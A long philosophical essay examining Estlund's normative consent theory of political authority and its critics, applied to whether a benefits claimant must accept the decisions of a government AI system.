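People who make the direct authority objection accept that the attendant has authority and dispute only its source. Maring (2017) goes further in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, and thinks that because authority is a controversial moral power, we should believe in it only if it explains some duty or permission that we can't explain equally well without it.

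Maring adapts Edmundson's Foghorn example. You shout a good plan during an emergency, but over the panic people can hear only Foghorn, who has a different but equally good plan. They should follow his orders rather than yours, but only because he is louder. Maring thinks Joe should see the flight attendant in the same way, as someone well placed to coordinate the rescue.

Actual consent passes Maring's test. Suppose every citizen of a country has expressly agreed to obey its laws, and one of them drives recklessly. He endangers people, and he also ignores a law that he helped make authoritative. If we mention only the danger, we leave out part of what he did wrong. Joe has never given the attendant authority in this way, so Maring sees no similar omission in his case.

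Estlund's best evidence of authority is Joe's duty to fetch the bandages despite the attendant's small mistake. Maring divides such cases by whether Joe has a separate reason to obey. For instance, if Joe sees panic rising among the other passengers, obeying in public might stop them all from going their own ways. That reason can explain his duty without authority. If he has no separate reason, disobeying will do no harm and will help the injured slightly more. Maring thinks it is then just as plausible to deny that Joe has a duty as to say that he has one.

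The last claim will not convince everyone. Anyone confident that Joe should fetch the bandages even when nothing else depends on it has some evidence of authority. But Estlund needs that judgement to be fairly secure, and it is unlikely to be secure in a case where obedience serves no purpose and slightly harms the injured.

Edmundson doubts that there are any clear and undisputed cases of normative consent. Estlund replies that his theory is meant to explain authority where we already recognise it, not to help us identify it. He accepts that an order can lead to a duty even if the person giving it has no authority. If a drowning man shouts "Get in and help me!", you may have a duty to help, but you would have had the same duty if he had only shouted that he was drowning. If a tyrant will punish the whole population unless you obey his petulant child, you should do as the child says, but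 because of the threatened punishment rather than because the child said so.

Estlund admits he has no full analysis to separate these cases from real authority, but says he doesn't need one. He thinks a citizen's duty to obey a competent democracy, once established, would be a clear case of authority. This may be enough for a theory that only aims to explain authority. But he also uses Joe's story as evidence that wrongful refusals are null, so it matters whether the attendant is an authority or more like Foghorn.

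### The connection to the will

Estlund also brought consent into his theory because he held that nobody has authority over a person without some connection to that person's will, a condition he called the quasi-voluntarist constraint. Consent theorists require that she actually agreed, while Estlund required only that she would have agreed if someone had asked her and she had chosen permissibly. A theory on which the facts create authority directly doesn't meet even this weaker condition. So if the constraint is sound, it is a reason to prefer normative consent to such a theory.

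Richardson doubted that this was a real connection to the will, and asked what conception of autonomy could support it. Estlund replied that appealing to autonomy would only raise the question of why autonomy matters. He offered the constraint as plausible in itself, and as another provisional leap. He conceded that it would be an exaggeration to say that normative consent makes authority compatible with self-government, since it can put a person under authority against her will.

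In later work he retreated further. He describes an unconscious musician whose doctors must choose between removing the fingers of his left hand, which would end his career as a saxophonist, and letting a disease spread until he can no longer sing. What the musician would consent to is connected to his will because it depends on his own beliefs and desires, but what a person would choose if she acted permissibly may have no such connection. If eating a sandwich were the only permissible thing to do, you would eat it if you acted permissibly, whether or not you were hungry.

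Estlund still thinks that in some cases a person's own aims may be connected to whether someone has authority over her. Suppose Jen has said that she will help Len clean the garage some Saturday soon, and he asks her to follow his instructions tomorrow. She is free to refuse if she has important plans, but otherwise refusing might be wrong. Her aims therefore help determine whether she is under his authority. But Estlund no longer relies on this connection, and he doesn't grant that authority requires one. He calls the distinctive part of his theory anti-voluntarist because its point is that some exercises of the will have no moral effect.

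This describes the theory more accurately, but it leaves Estlund more exposed to the bypass objection. Enoch borrows a distinction from Jeremy Waldron between consent theories that appeal to a person's will and those that appeal to her reasons. Hypothetical consent doesn't engage the will, because nobody has actually consented. If it matters because of the person's reasons, those reasons may be enough on their own. Estlund points out that we can't even state a duty to consent without mentioning consent. But he accepts that this doesn't show that the duty explains anything, so his case again depends on the power of refusal and the failure of that power.

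### What follows for Mara

Hall proposes judging theories of authority partly by whether they could establish authority when the state, or a person's relationship to it, changes. This standard is useful in Mara's case because the agency is changing how it makes decisions about her. If the direct authority objection succeeds, she may still be bound, but the case for binding her has to rest on the facts about the agency and the AI system, and the wrongness of her refusal adds nothing to them.

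The most important fact is that the system would halve the agency's errors, but it would do so whether or not Mara obeys. If it mistakenly orders her to repay $900, her payment won't make decisions about anyone else more accurate. The attendant, by contrast, needs Joe's help to rescue people.

The agency could argue that it can't run a benefits system if people repay only what they think they owe. This is a better argument for a duty to pay, but it was equally good when caseworkers made the decisions, because it supports obeying the agency under any reasonably competent method of deciding. On Maring's view, the agency would also need a reason why Mara should pay even when its order is mistaken, for example that ignoring the order would disrupt payments to other claimants.

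Mara's doubts would also matter differently. On Estlund's theory, even a mistaken doubt could free her if it made refusing permissible. If the facts alone determine her duty, a mistaken doubt doesn't free her unless what she has reason to believe is one of those facts. On that view, a real defect in the system could free her even if she had never suspected it.

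## Does a wrongful refusal also permit others to act against a person?

So far the argument has been about what Mara has to do, but a benefits agency also does things to people. It reads their medical records, recovers money from their bank accounts and shares their details with other departments. These are impositions, which are acts done to a person, or to her body, property or data, rather than duties to obey. If a wrongful refusal also counted as consent to impositions, an agency that could show Mara was wrong to refuse the AI system could treat her as having agreed to whatever the system did to her. Estlund thinks a wrongful refusal doesn't count as consent to impositions, though he has trouble explaining why.

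### Wrongful refusals that keep their force

Estlund accepts that a refusal can be wrong and still be binding on others. His clearest example is sex. He suggests that partners in a committed relationship may have promised not always to refuse each other, so a person who refuses too often may be breaking a promise. Even then, the other partner must not go ahead after any refusal. He later adds that when someone withdraws consent just to anger or frustrate a partner, the reason is bad but the partner must still stop.

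The same can be true of property. Suppose a friend who has often lent you his car asks to borrow yours to go to the cinema on a night when you don't need it. You would be wrong to refuse, but if you did, he still wouldn't be permitted to take it.

On the other side, Estlund describes a woman who never agrees to let her roommate play the stereo. He ought to ask first, but she has a duty not to refuse every time, and after enough refusals her "no" is null and he may turn the stereo on. Edmundson prefers to say that she has forfeited her right to object. Estlund replies that this is his own view in other words, since a null refusal is one that no longer forbids the music.

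The two descriptions may not be quite the same. People forfeit a right by what they have done with it, and the roommate loses hers because she has refused repeatedly. If she had refused only once, out of spite, her refusal would have been wrong, but it isn't clear that he could have ignored it. The stereo case therefore shows that someone who keeps abusing a power to refuse can lose it. Estlund needs more than that for authority, since Joe refuses the flight attendant only once. Mara also refuses the agency only once.

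In a later example of Estlund's, your dog has settled in your neighbour's yard, you ask if you may go in and get it, and he says no simply to frustrate you. His refusal is wrong, but if the dog is safe and will soon come out by itself, you may still have to stay out of the yard. Estlund also imagines versions in which the dog will die unless you reach it at once, or people will die if you can't retrieve it. He uses these only to make it obvious that the refusal is wrong, and leaves open whether you may go in.

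Most people would probably say that you may go in to save a life. An emergency can outweigh a refusal without making it null. If the neighbour's refusal were null, you could walk in as freely as if he had said yes, even when the dog was only lying in the sun. An agency that needed someone's records to stop an epidemic might have a good case for reading them, but only because of the emergency and only while it lasted.

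Frank doubts that the refusals in the sex and car examples are wrongful. If a roommate has lent you his car, you owe him a favour, but you could repay it by driving him to the cinema or paying for a taxi. Similarly, any duty between partners would be too general to require consent on a particular occasion. If the refusals aren't wrongful, the examples can't show that it is still wrong to act against a wrongful refusal.

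Another of Estlund's examples is harder to dismiss in this way. In it, you ought to let someone touch you because it would do him a great deal of good. Frank answers that this person most likely already has a right to touch you, and that by giving permission you would only be letting him know this. That is hard to believe, because a grieving colleague may not hug you after you have said no, even if he badly needs the hug and you are unkind to refuse it.

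### The line between duties and impositions

Estlund admits that he doesn't know what decides whether a wrongful refusal is null, but he notices a difference between his examples. If the refusal were null in the sex or car case, somebody else would be permitted to interfere with your body or your property. A null refusal of authority doesn't permit anyone to do anything, not even the authority to give orders. It means only that if the authority does give orders, you have a duty to obey them. Whether the attendant may shout instructions at Joe is a separate question from whether Joe must follow them.

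This leaves room for an authority that people must obey but that isn't permitted to force them to. Estlund suggests in *Democratic Authority* that "maybe law is like sex in this way", so that it would be impermissible to enforce the law against someone who refused consent, even if the refusal was wrong. By 2011 he rather doubted that state coercion works like this, but he wasn't prepared to call the idea ridiculous. Normative consent doesn't settle whether a wrongful refusal rules out enforcement.

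In later work, Estlund proposes that the line holds because people have a weightier interest in not being liable to imposition than in being free of duties. This makes the line less sharp, since it would then depend on how weighty the interests are. He allows that a null refusal might permit some trivial impositions, and that even a wrongful refusal might block some especially burdensome duties. He calls the line an important unanswered question and says the theory needs more work here before anyone should accept it.

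### Riding roughshod and the five dollars

Gopal Sreenivasan was one of two critics who tested the theory on cases where one person wants to do something to another. As Estlund reports the argument in *Oh, But You Should Have* (2009), Sreenivasan proposes that one person may act on another without her consent, or override her refusal, if "it would be much better, all things considered". This applies the bypass objection to permissions, since the facts that make her refusal wrong would justify the action directly.

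Estlund replies that Sreenivasan's objection misses his view, because normative consent was never meant to show that anyone may do anything to anyone. He then tries to rebuild the objection for authority, considering whether one person might have authority over another whenever it would be better if the second obeyed. But someone can have authority even when obeying wouldn't be best, because other duties can outweigh the duty to obey. So a principle about what would be better doesn't correctly identify when someone has authority.

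The complaint is fair as a defence of Estlund, but Sreenivasan's principle could still be useful to the agency. Without appealing to consent, the agency could argue that processing everyone's medical records would be much better, all things considered, because it would prevent 6,000 wrong decisions a year. The principle is plausible if someone needs your car to get to hospital, but less plausible if he wants to see a film, even if he would enjoy the film far more than you would mind lending the car. The agency's case is more serious than the film but lacks the urgency of the trip to hospital, and the agency would have to argue it on those terms.

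Edmundson imagines a destitute man, blameless for his situation, who asks a wealthy man for a $5 bill to buy food he desperately needs. The wealthy man refuses, which is very wrong. In a dire enough emergency, the destitute man might be justified in taking the bill by force. But Edmundson argues that if wrongful refusals can be null, we should be able to treat the wealthy man as having actually given the money away, and this seems wrong.

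Estlund agrees that it would be wrong. He calls the idea "normative transfer" and says his theory doesn't imply it. Under normative transfer, the money would already belong to the destitute man, so he could guard it against its former owner, and perhaps take it from that person's hand if they were slow to let go. Normative consent has no such results because it "permits nothing". Richardson rejects other parts of the theory but defends this limit. He thinks the difference between authorising someone to give orders and permitting him to act is the right place to stop, and that it is an adequate answer to Sreenivasan.

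Limiting the theory to authority keeps Edmundson's story from being a counterexample. But if a refusal loses its effect because it is wrong, the limit doesn't explain why this should happen when someone proposes to give orders and not when he asks for $5. Estlund needs a reason to think that people who refuse wrongly keep control over their bodies and property but lose control over their duties.

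### Heavy taxes and light touches

Estlund's proposed reason, that people have a weightier interest in avoiding impositions than in avoiding duties, is weakest when the duty is expensive and the imposition slight, a problem he raises himself. He wants his theory to explain why people must pay taxes that take a significant fraction of their income. So someone who wrongly refuses the state's authority would still owe, say, $15,000 a year, even though they could forbid a gentle touch by wrongly refusing it.

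The result looks backwards if we measure these interests by what people would give up to protect them. Many people would briefly put up with a stranger's hand on their arm to be rid of a $15,000 tax bill. The neighbour with the dog in his yard also keeps his power to refuse, even though he would lose almost nothing if you went in, so it doesn't help much to say that bodies are special.

A better explanation may be that a duty leaves the action to the person who has it. If Mara owes $15,000, the money stays in her account until she sends it. If she decides not to send it, she does wrong, but nobody has done anything to her. Someone who touches her after she has said no overrides her decision. This explanation fits the car and the yard as well as the body, and it doesn't depend on how burdensome the imposition is.

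However, a consent theorist could use the same explanation against Estlund. Simmons and Green think that people should control which duties others can impose on them, and that this control matters regardless of how burdensome the duties are. A consent theorist could fairly ask why it should matter so much when a neighbour wants to cross a lawn but so little when a state wants to create a duty to hand over a third of someone's income.

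Estlund could reply that we never had full control over our duties. He begins his original essay by pointing out that duties can befall us, such as a duty to help someone in need or to repair damage we caused by accident. Permission for other people to handle our bodies and belongings doesn't normally befall us this way. This difference makes the line more plausible. But consent theorists think we should control whether we have a duty to do what a particular person says, and the duties in his examples aren't of that kind.

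The tax example also depends on leaving out collection. People dislike a heavy tax partly because the state will take the money if they don't pay, and Estlund's argument covers only the duty to pay. Leaving out collection makes it easier to accept that a wrongful refusal doesn't cancel the tax, but it also means the argument covers less of what tax offices do.

### Which AI decisions are commands?

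If we accept the line for now, we can use it to sort the decisions a government might hand over to AI. The table shows what would follow if it were wrong to refuse the system's authority.

| What happens | Kind of act | What the wrongful refusal could establish |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system sends a tax demand | Command | A duty to pay, even if the sum is a little too high |
| A flood-warning system orders a street to evacuate | Command | A duty to leave |
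| A benefits system turns down a claim | Withheld good | No duty to do anything, and no permission to withhold what the agency owes |
| A system analyses someone's personal data | Imposition | No permission to use the data |
| A system gives a defendant a high risk score and a judge detains him | Advice, then imposition | No permission to detain him |
| A system takes money from a bank account | Imposition | No permission to take it |

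The evacuation order is the case closest to Estlund's plane crash. A resident may rightly believe that her own house will stay dry and still have a duty to leave when the order comes. But the argument doesn't allow a fire crew to carry her out. The crew might have other grounds, for example if she were keeping her children in the house.

Many public decisions combine a command with an imposition. Suppose the tax system sends a demand and takes the money automatically if nobody pays within 30 days. The letter is a command, and the withdrawal on day 31 is an imposition, although one program produces both. An agency with enough access to people's accounts might skip the letter. If the benefits agency deducts an overpayment of $900 from Mara's next few payments, it gives her no order to obey. As software carries out more decisions by itself, normative consent becomes less relevant to them.

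Detention combines a command, such as an order to report to the jail by noon, with an imposition, such as locking the cell door. The argument wouldn't permit anyone to hold the defendant once he reported, and it may not even give him a duty to report. That duty would be very burdensome, and Estlund allows that even a wrongful refusal might block duties of that kind. His theory doesn't tell us how burdensome a duty has to be for a refusal to block it.

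Personal data is a less clear case because Estlund's examples concern bodies and physical property. Still, a system that analyses Mara's records does something with information about her while she does nothing, so it belongs with the car and the yard, not the orders. If only weighty interests are protected, the agency might be permitted to use something minor, like her postcode, but this would be much harder to claim for her psychiatric history.

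Rejecting a claim doesn't interfere with anything the claimant already has, but if she qualifies for the benefit, the agency is withholding money it owes her. If she had actually agreed to accept the system's decisions as final, she might have given up her right to complain when it got her claim wrong. But giving up that right would permit the agency to keep the money, and a wrongful refusal to agree can't create permissions. So even if she should have agreed, that doesn't excuse the mistake.

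This matters for the benefits agency because its 100,000 decisions a year are answers to claims, and the 6% error rate is for those answers. So even if normative consent is sound, it applies only to the instructions that go with the decisions, not to the decisions themselves, which are what the agency hopes to improve by using AI. It also gives the agency no right to enforce those instructions.

### Mara's documents and her medical records

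Suppose Mara has applied for disability benefits and wrongly refused the system's authority. The system tells her to send a letter from her doctor and last year's payslips by 1 March. If Estlund is right, she has a duty to send them, even if the payslips turn out to be unnecessary.

The agency also wants to feed Mara's full medical history into the system. It would be doing this to her data, so her wrongful refusal of the system's authority doesn't permit it. If her hospital offers to send the file directly, the agency can't accept on the ground that she ought to have agreed.

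Signing a release form is an action, so the agency could order Mara to sign one. If its authority extends that far, she has a duty to sign. But if she doesn't sign, the agency still has no permission for the imposition, just as your friend has no permission to take your car when you wrongly keep the keys.

If she signs because she believes she ought to, her consent may well be valid, since acting on a duty isn't the same as acting under a threat. Its validity is more doubtful if the agency has told her that she will otherwise lose the money she lives on. There must also be limits on the kinds of consent an authority can order people to give. Nobody could have the authority to order someone to agree to sex, and ordering this woman to open her whole medical history to a new computer system might also go too far.

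If Mara ignores the instruction to send the doctor's letter, the agency may be unable to tell whether she qualifies, and it could reasonably decline to pay until it can. A caseworker could do the same, because the reason would be the missing evidence, not her refusal of the system. Fining her or searching her home for the payslips would be an imposition. The agency might have a right to do these things under the law that governed its caseworkers, but it would have to show that this law is legitimate and covers decisions made by the AI system.

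## When is it wrong to refuse a proposed authority?

So far we have mostly supposed that Mara was wrong to refuse the AI system, and asked what would follow. It was easy to suppose this about Joe, who was surrounded by injured people. It is harder to say why anyone would be wrong to refuse a court or a government. In chapter 8 of *Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that people would be wrong to refuse a system that meets an urgent need, if no reasonable person could deny that it works tolerably well.

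### Prejuria

Estlund imagines Prejuria, a community without courts. Its people agree that theft, assault and fraud are unjust, and they have well-known rules about how to punish them. At least a dozen residents say they saw a shopkeeper, Prudence Powers, sneaking out of the back of a rival's store just before it burned down. A year later, nobody will talk to her or buy from her, and nobody steps in when people attack her in public. She stays at home, living on what little she can make for herself, and some of the rougher residents might kill her.

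The story has two other versions. In one, the church fathers meet on Friday nights and announce on Saturday mornings what should happen to whom. They want Powers confined to her home for nineteen years. In the other, a private group called Citizens for Public Justice picks six citizens at random to hear the case for and against each accused person and decide whether to impose the punishment. No law set up these juries and nobody has consented to them. If they have authority, it is what Estlund calls original authority, because it doesn't come from consent or any earlier political decision.

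Estlund argues that Prejurians would be wrong to refuse the juries' authority, but that anyone who reasonably doubts the church fathers may refuse theirs. He thinks no reasonable person could doubt that properly constituted juries would do better than leaving people to punish each other. A reasonable person could doubt this about the church fathers, who are all men of one religion, even if they would judge better than the juries.

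He also offers the antivigilante principle as a separate reason to think the juries have authority. Once a community has an adequate public system of judgment and punishment, private punishment is wrong, even if the system has acquitted a guilty person. Villagers without courts may throw a known thief out of the tavern, but once a jury has acquitted him, they have to leave him alone. Many people who doubt that there is a general duty to obey the law would still accept this principle.

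But they could accept it without thinking that juries have authority, because we often give other people duties without having authority over them. If you step into the road, a driver has to slow down. Estlund replies that the driver's duty is a side effect of your crossing, whereas preventing private punishment is a large part of why we have juries. He compares juries to someone who forbids other people to ask her out by wearing a wedding ring, though she hasn't commanded anything. The comparison shows that we can create duties on purpose without giving orders, but it is less helpful as an example of authority, which works through commands.

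### Whose objections count?

The contrast between the juries and the church fathers relies on Estlund's general acceptability requirement. A political justification may not rest on claims open to objection from a qualified point of view, meaning an outlook reasonable enough for its objections to count. Estlund does not fully specify which outlooks qualify, but he excludes crazy and vicious ones. If a man opposes equal voting rights because he thinks his race should rule the others, his objection does not count.

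A point of view can be qualified even if it is false. Suppose that Christianity is true, and that someone wants to make Bible study compulsory because schools should teach the most important truths. A non-Christian who objects is mistaken about religion, but Estlund thinks the objection still defeats the justification. He argues that caring about truth doesn't require us to count only correct objections, because we should also care about the truth about when people may coerce each other. That truth may be that they need a justification others can reasonably accept.

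This answer shows that the requirement is compatible with caring about truth, but not that the requirement is correct. Enoch was criticizing this part of the theory when he complained that it lacked positive argument. Estlund replies that he does offer some argument, since the requirement extends the familiar idea of religious toleration, but he accepts that it isn't much. He treats the requirement as another provisional leap.

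Many objections can count as qualified. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund thinks that even if we adjusted the educated group to remove any imbalance of race, sex or religion, someone could reasonably suspect that its members shared another, unidentified bias that did more harm than their education did good. Critics complained that Estlund was giving decisive weight to speculation. He replied that he wasn't asking everyone to share the suspicion, only whether someone who had it could be dismissed as unreasonable.

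Estlund's best support for this is that officials have used literacy tests for voters to disadvantage people because of their race. Even if a new test had no measurable racial effect, it would still seem reasonable to worry that it favoured people with some other shared bias. He sees no good way to object to the test unless worries like this count.

If objecting is this easy, though, people may be able to object to the juries too. The six jurors would come from a town that already shuns Powers, and someone could reasonably suspect that they would convict her whatever the evidence. A properly constituted jury would exclude people with an obvious grudge, but Estlund also counts suspicions about biases that nobody knows how to detect as grounds for objecting.

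The philosopher Yuval Eylon raised a similar problem for majority rule. Estlund answers that giving some people extra votes requires claiming that they are wiser than everyone else, whereas majority rule singles nobody out. People therefore have one less thing to object to, but Estlund still has to claim that majority rule does better than chance. He says he isn't sure whether reasonable people could deny that democracy has done so historically. His argument therefore relies partly on an improved democracy, in which voters care more about the common good.

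In *Judges and Juries*, Studebaker challenges the contrast between juries and experts by looking at how we use judges and juries. The Netherlands, for example, leaves criminal trials to professional judges, and few people would conclude that the Dutch may take justice into their own hands. Estlund could say that Dutch judges get their authority from a democratic state, whereas the church fathers appointed themselves. This is a good reply, but it limits his objection to the church fathers to experts whose claim to rule rests on their expertise alone.

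### The two benchmarks

Estlund requires a political system to make better decisions than a random procedure would, and to be the best available way of making them, or nearly the best. It doesn't have to be highly reliable, but every qualified point of view must be able to accept that it meets both requirements.

He explains randomness with the example of a basement water alarm. Suppose the floor is wet one day in ten. If it is also wet on one in ten of the days when the alarm sounds, you learn nothing from the alarm. Similarly, a political system is no better than random if it is no more likely to pass a law when justice requires it than when justice doesn't, and the laws it passes are no more likely than other possible laws to be ones that justice permits. To be better than random, it must do better in at least one of these respects and no worse in the other.

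A program can have a low error rate and still be random in Estlund's sense. If 88% of the claims that reached the benefits agency deserved rejection, a program that rejected every claim would be wrong 12% of the time, just like the caseworkers. It would still be random, because it would be no more likely to approve a good claim than a bad one.

Because some mistakes matter more than others, Estlund suggests looking first at six disasters, which he calls primary bads: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. If a democracy is far better than random at avoiding these, it is probably better than random overall once we weight decisions by importance. He doesn't try to show that democracies do avoid them, which would take a lot of evidence about particular institutions.

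The other benchmark depends on what else is available. Estlund thinks we expect trials to be very reliable because we assume that very reliable trials are possible. If the best available trials were only moderately reliable, he thinks we would still have to comply with their verdicts. A wiser group of rulers counts as available only if every qualified point of view can accept that they are wiser, so a democracy can have authority even if some experts would govern better.

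The same benchmark could also count against an existing system. If every reasonable person could see that a new kind of trial made far fewer mistakes, the old kind would no longer be nearly the best. Estlund doesn't say how close to the best a system must be. That would be useful to know for the benefits agency, where one method makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

### Why would anyone have a duty to agree?

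If the juries meet both benchmarks, Prejurians can't excuse their refusal by saying that the juries don't work. But lacking one excuse doesn't give people a duty to agree, so Estlund also needs a positive reason why they should.

He starts with the duty to help with great humanitarian problems such as poverty. He argues that living without any system of justice is also a disaster, so people have a duty to do their fair share to end it. A fair share is a contribution that would solve the problem, or greatly reduce it, if everyone made a similar one. This differs from the older argument that citizens must obey because they take benefits that other people's cooperation provides. It is hard to explain on that older argument why people who never sought the benefits must obey, but you can have a duty to help relieve poverty even if you gain nothing from it.

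The need has to be urgent, because great value alone doesn't create a duty to take orders, as in Estlund's example of the temple. The general acceptability requirement suggests that you needn't obey the temple's builder partly because people of other religions can reasonably doubt that the temple is worth building. But this can't be the whole explanation, because you could still decline to take orders from the builder of a new concert hall even if everyone agreed it would be magnificent. Courts are different because people suffer badly without them.

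Estlund argues that a humanitarian duty can require Prejurians to support the juries of Prejuria in particular, even though people everywhere need justice. He asks us to imagine that the charity Oxfam opened offices around the world, each telling local people what to contribute. He thinks you would then have to do what your local office asked instead of acting on your own. It likewise makes sense to provide justice district by district.

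The example helps explain which authority you should obey if you have to obey one, but it is less convincing as evidence that you have to obey one at all. Suppose your local office asked for $200 and you sent $250 to another charity that you reasonably thought was better. Many people would say you had done your share.

### Promising and obeying

This is a general difficulty for arguments that start from a duty to help. A Prejurian might offer to walk frightened neighbours home every night and otherwise ignore the juries. Estlund avoids the difficulty by arguing that people owe a promise to obey, which he treats as equivalent to consent. If the Prejurian had promised to obey the juries, she couldn't keep her promise by doing some other good deed. He thinks the same is true if she hasn't promised but would have been wrong not to.

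He therefore distinguishes the enforcement task of bringing people under an adequate system of justice from the commitment task of getting them to promise to obey one. A promise contributes to the commitment task as soon as people make it, but to the enforcement task only if they keep it. Its contribution to the commitment task can create a duty only if that task is important in its own right.

Estlund uses examples to show that a promise can matter even when an incentive would work just as well. A host whose friend will almost certainly come to dinner on Sunday could make this even more likely by mentioning that he will open the friend's favourite wine, but he might still prefer a promise. Danielle's parents, who help her pay for college, might prefer that she promise to repay them, even if a tax incentive would work equally well. Doctors take an oath, although tougher malpractice laws might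 improve their conduct just as much.

These examples show that we often want promises for more than their effects, but we need a further reason to think that people have a duty to make them. The friend does nothing wrong by saying he will probably come. Doctors may well have a duty to take their oath, but they chose to become doctors, whereas most Prejurians presumably just live in Prejuria.

Estlund says his argument would also work if promises mattered only because they made people more likely to act. This seems to concede too much to his critics. If promises to obey matter only because they produce obedience, then the authority rests on the need for obedience, and the direct authority objection applies again.

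Nobody has to collect these promises. Estlund points out that the commitment task is important only in the imagined situation where there is no authority yet and someone asks for consent. Once people are under the authority, promising is no longer important.

Basing the duty on a promise also changes how we should measure its burden. Obeying the law can be an extreme burden if the state orders you to fight in a war, and a duty to help others might not require so much. Estlund instead measures the burden of accepting authority, when each person has only a small chance of receiving the worst orders. He quotes Rousseau's remark that we accept the death penalty to protect ourselves from murderers, without expecting to be hanged.

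Suppose one claimant in a hundred will get a mistaken order to repay $900. The expected cost of these orders is $9 per claimant, which is hardly a reason to refuse the agency's authority. But a claimant who gets one still owes the full $900, because her duty is as strict as if she had promised.

This is less persuasive when people know their risks are unequal. If the agency often misjudges a rare illness, a claimant who has it might face a one-in-five chance of the mistaken order, with an expected cost of $180. Estlund accepts that some costs are high enough to cancel the duty to consent. If we count costs at the moment of acceptance, we should include those this claimant can already foresee, so she might be permitted to refuse even if refusing would be wrong for most people.

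### Do working states need promises?

Prejurians need assurance that other people will obey the juries, because they have never had a justice system. People in an established democracy can already see that most of their neighbours obey the law. Estlund reports that Henry Richardson therefore objected that ordinary social capital might provide all the assurance people need. If it does, promising to obey would add nothing important, and refusing wouldn't be wrong.

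Estlund replies that working states have a compliance gap between how much people obey now and how much they would obey if they generally believed the law had authority over them. He cites a US Internal Revenue Service estimate that domestic tax evasion cost the government $353 billion in 2001. If better compliance could pay for urgent public projects, people might have a duty to help close the gap by promising to obey.

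The $353 billion doesn't measure the gap, because some people evade taxes knowing it is wrong, and believing in the law's authority might not change what they do. Estlund guesses that much lawbreaking comes from people who think they are justified, and that they could hardly think so if they had promised to obey. If such people accounted for a tenth of the evasion, they would add about $35 billion to the gap. Other people may pay their taxes now only because they believe in the law's authority, and Estlund also counts what they would stop paying if they lost that belief.

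He grants that some of the loss is offset, since the evaders benefit from the money they keep and tax rates are probably higher than they would be if everyone paid. He presents his conclusion as a claim or conjecture, which seems right because noncompliance is clearly expensive, but we don't know how much of it promises would prevent.

On this reply, the duty to consent also depends on what else would work. If a government could collect most of the missing tax by taking it directly from wages, promises would add less, and refusing to make one might not be wrong. For the benefits agency, the relevant question would be how much extra noncompliance results from people not accepting the AI system's authority. If claimants sent in their documents just as reliably whatever they thought of the system, Mara's refusal would not reduce compliance.

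### Can an authority bind people who reasonably doubt it?

Estlund's remarks about reasonable doubt are hard to reconcile. In chapter 7 he says that authority can exist without a generally acceptable justification, as long as people have a duty to consent to it. Yet in his Prejuria example, people may refuse the church fathers because the claim that they have superior judgment is open to qualified objection. In chapter 3 he says that the general acceptability requirement applies only to legitimacy, and that a weaker requirement applies to authority. Elsewhere he applies the general acceptability requirement to authority as well.

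The best way to reconcile most of this is to let doubt work differently in the two cases. For legitimacy, a justification fails if any qualified objection to it is possible, even one that nobody holds. Estlund defends this standard because people change their minds, and a middle-aged citizen shouldn't be stuck with a justification he accepted in college. A merely possible objection therefore protects everyone, including people who don't share it, from coercion that relies on that justification.

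Authority over a particular person depends on whether she would be wrong to refuse it, and this can depend on what she actually believes. Estlund's wording in the Prejuria chapter supports this reading, since he says that consent to the church fathers isn't morally required of any citizen who doubts, from within a qualified point of view, that the fathers would be more accurate than anarchy. It would be harsh to require her to promise to obey people who she reasonably thinks will judge no better than a mob.

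Her doubt doesn't excuse a neighbour who doesn't share it. A devout Prejurian who was sure the church fathers judged well might be wrong to refuse them. He would then be under their authority, even though they couldn't justify it to everyone. Estlund allows this possibility in chapter 7. A person's own reasonable doubt would be the weaker counterpart he mentions in chapter 3.

This reading doesn't fit the passages where Estlund says that authority too needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. It also weakens his case against epistocracy, because experts could have authority over everyone who trusted them, though their expertise still wouldn't justify enforcing their orders. We could avoid both problems by applying the full requirement to authority, but then what he says in chapter 7 would be false.

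It also leaves open whether a duty to obey can lapse when someone changes her mind. Suppose a Prejurian trusts the church fathers at 20 and comes to doubt them at 40. Her duty might still bind her if it is like a promise she should have made at 20, but her new doubt frees her if we ask each day whether she would be wrong to refuse. Estlund's point about changing one's mind favours asking again, although he made it about legitimacy.

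On this reading, Mara doesn't have to show that everyone may refuse the AI system, but her doubts must be sincere and must be about the system, not just one of its orders. She can't invent a doubt after a repayment order arrives. In Prejuria, people were excused if they doubted that the church fathers would do better than having no courts. Mara already has caseworkers who decide 88% of claims correctly, and it is easier to doubt that a new system would improve on them than to doubt that it would be better than nothing.

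## Could refusing useful automation of public decisions be wrong?

Mara can fall back on caseworkers who get most claims right, which makes it harder to show that she would be wrong to refuse the AI system. The benefits agency still has a serious argument against her, which follows Estlund's argument about the juries of Prejuria:

1. Disabled people urgently need correct decisions about their benefits, and everyone has a duty to do a fair share towards meeting this need.
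2. The AI system would make these decisions clearly better than the caseworkers do.
3. The system needs people in general to accept its authority.
4. Accepting its authority would cost Mara little.
5. It is wrong to refuse an authority when all of this is true of it.
6. So it would be wrong for Mara to refuse the system's authority.

Suppose two-thirds of the agency's mistakes are rejections of people who qualify, whether the caseworkers or the system make them. The caseworkers then wrongly reject 8,000 disabled people a year, and the system would wrongly reject 4,000. Mara can't excuse her refusal by saying that it makes no difference on its own, because Estlund measures a fair share by what would happen if everyone contributed something similar.

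The agency could add a fairness argument from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, which Danaher discusses in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Zarsky thinks automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, and suspects that some unease about it comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. If that were true of the caseworkers, refusing the system would help preserve an unfair advantage. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same biases into software, but he thinks careful designers might reduce those biases.

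### Improving a service that already works

A duty to help end a disaster, such as Prejuria's lack of courts, might not extend to accepting an improvement.

The agency's existence doesn't make the need less urgent. A man the agency wrongly turns away is no better off because it paid his neighbour. If a lifeboat crew regularly had to leave people in the water and a new boat would let it rescue half of them, we wouldn't call the new boat a luxury just because the crew had a good record.

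The number of ways to meet the need does change. Suppose a second caseworker read every claim and caught half of the mistakes. This would also reduce the error rate to 6%, so Mara could support it and still do her share for disabled people. The agency might reply that a second reading costs $100 a claim, or $10 million a year, which it would rather pay to claimants. That is a good reply if money is short, but it turns the argument into one about budgets, on which people can reasonably disagree.

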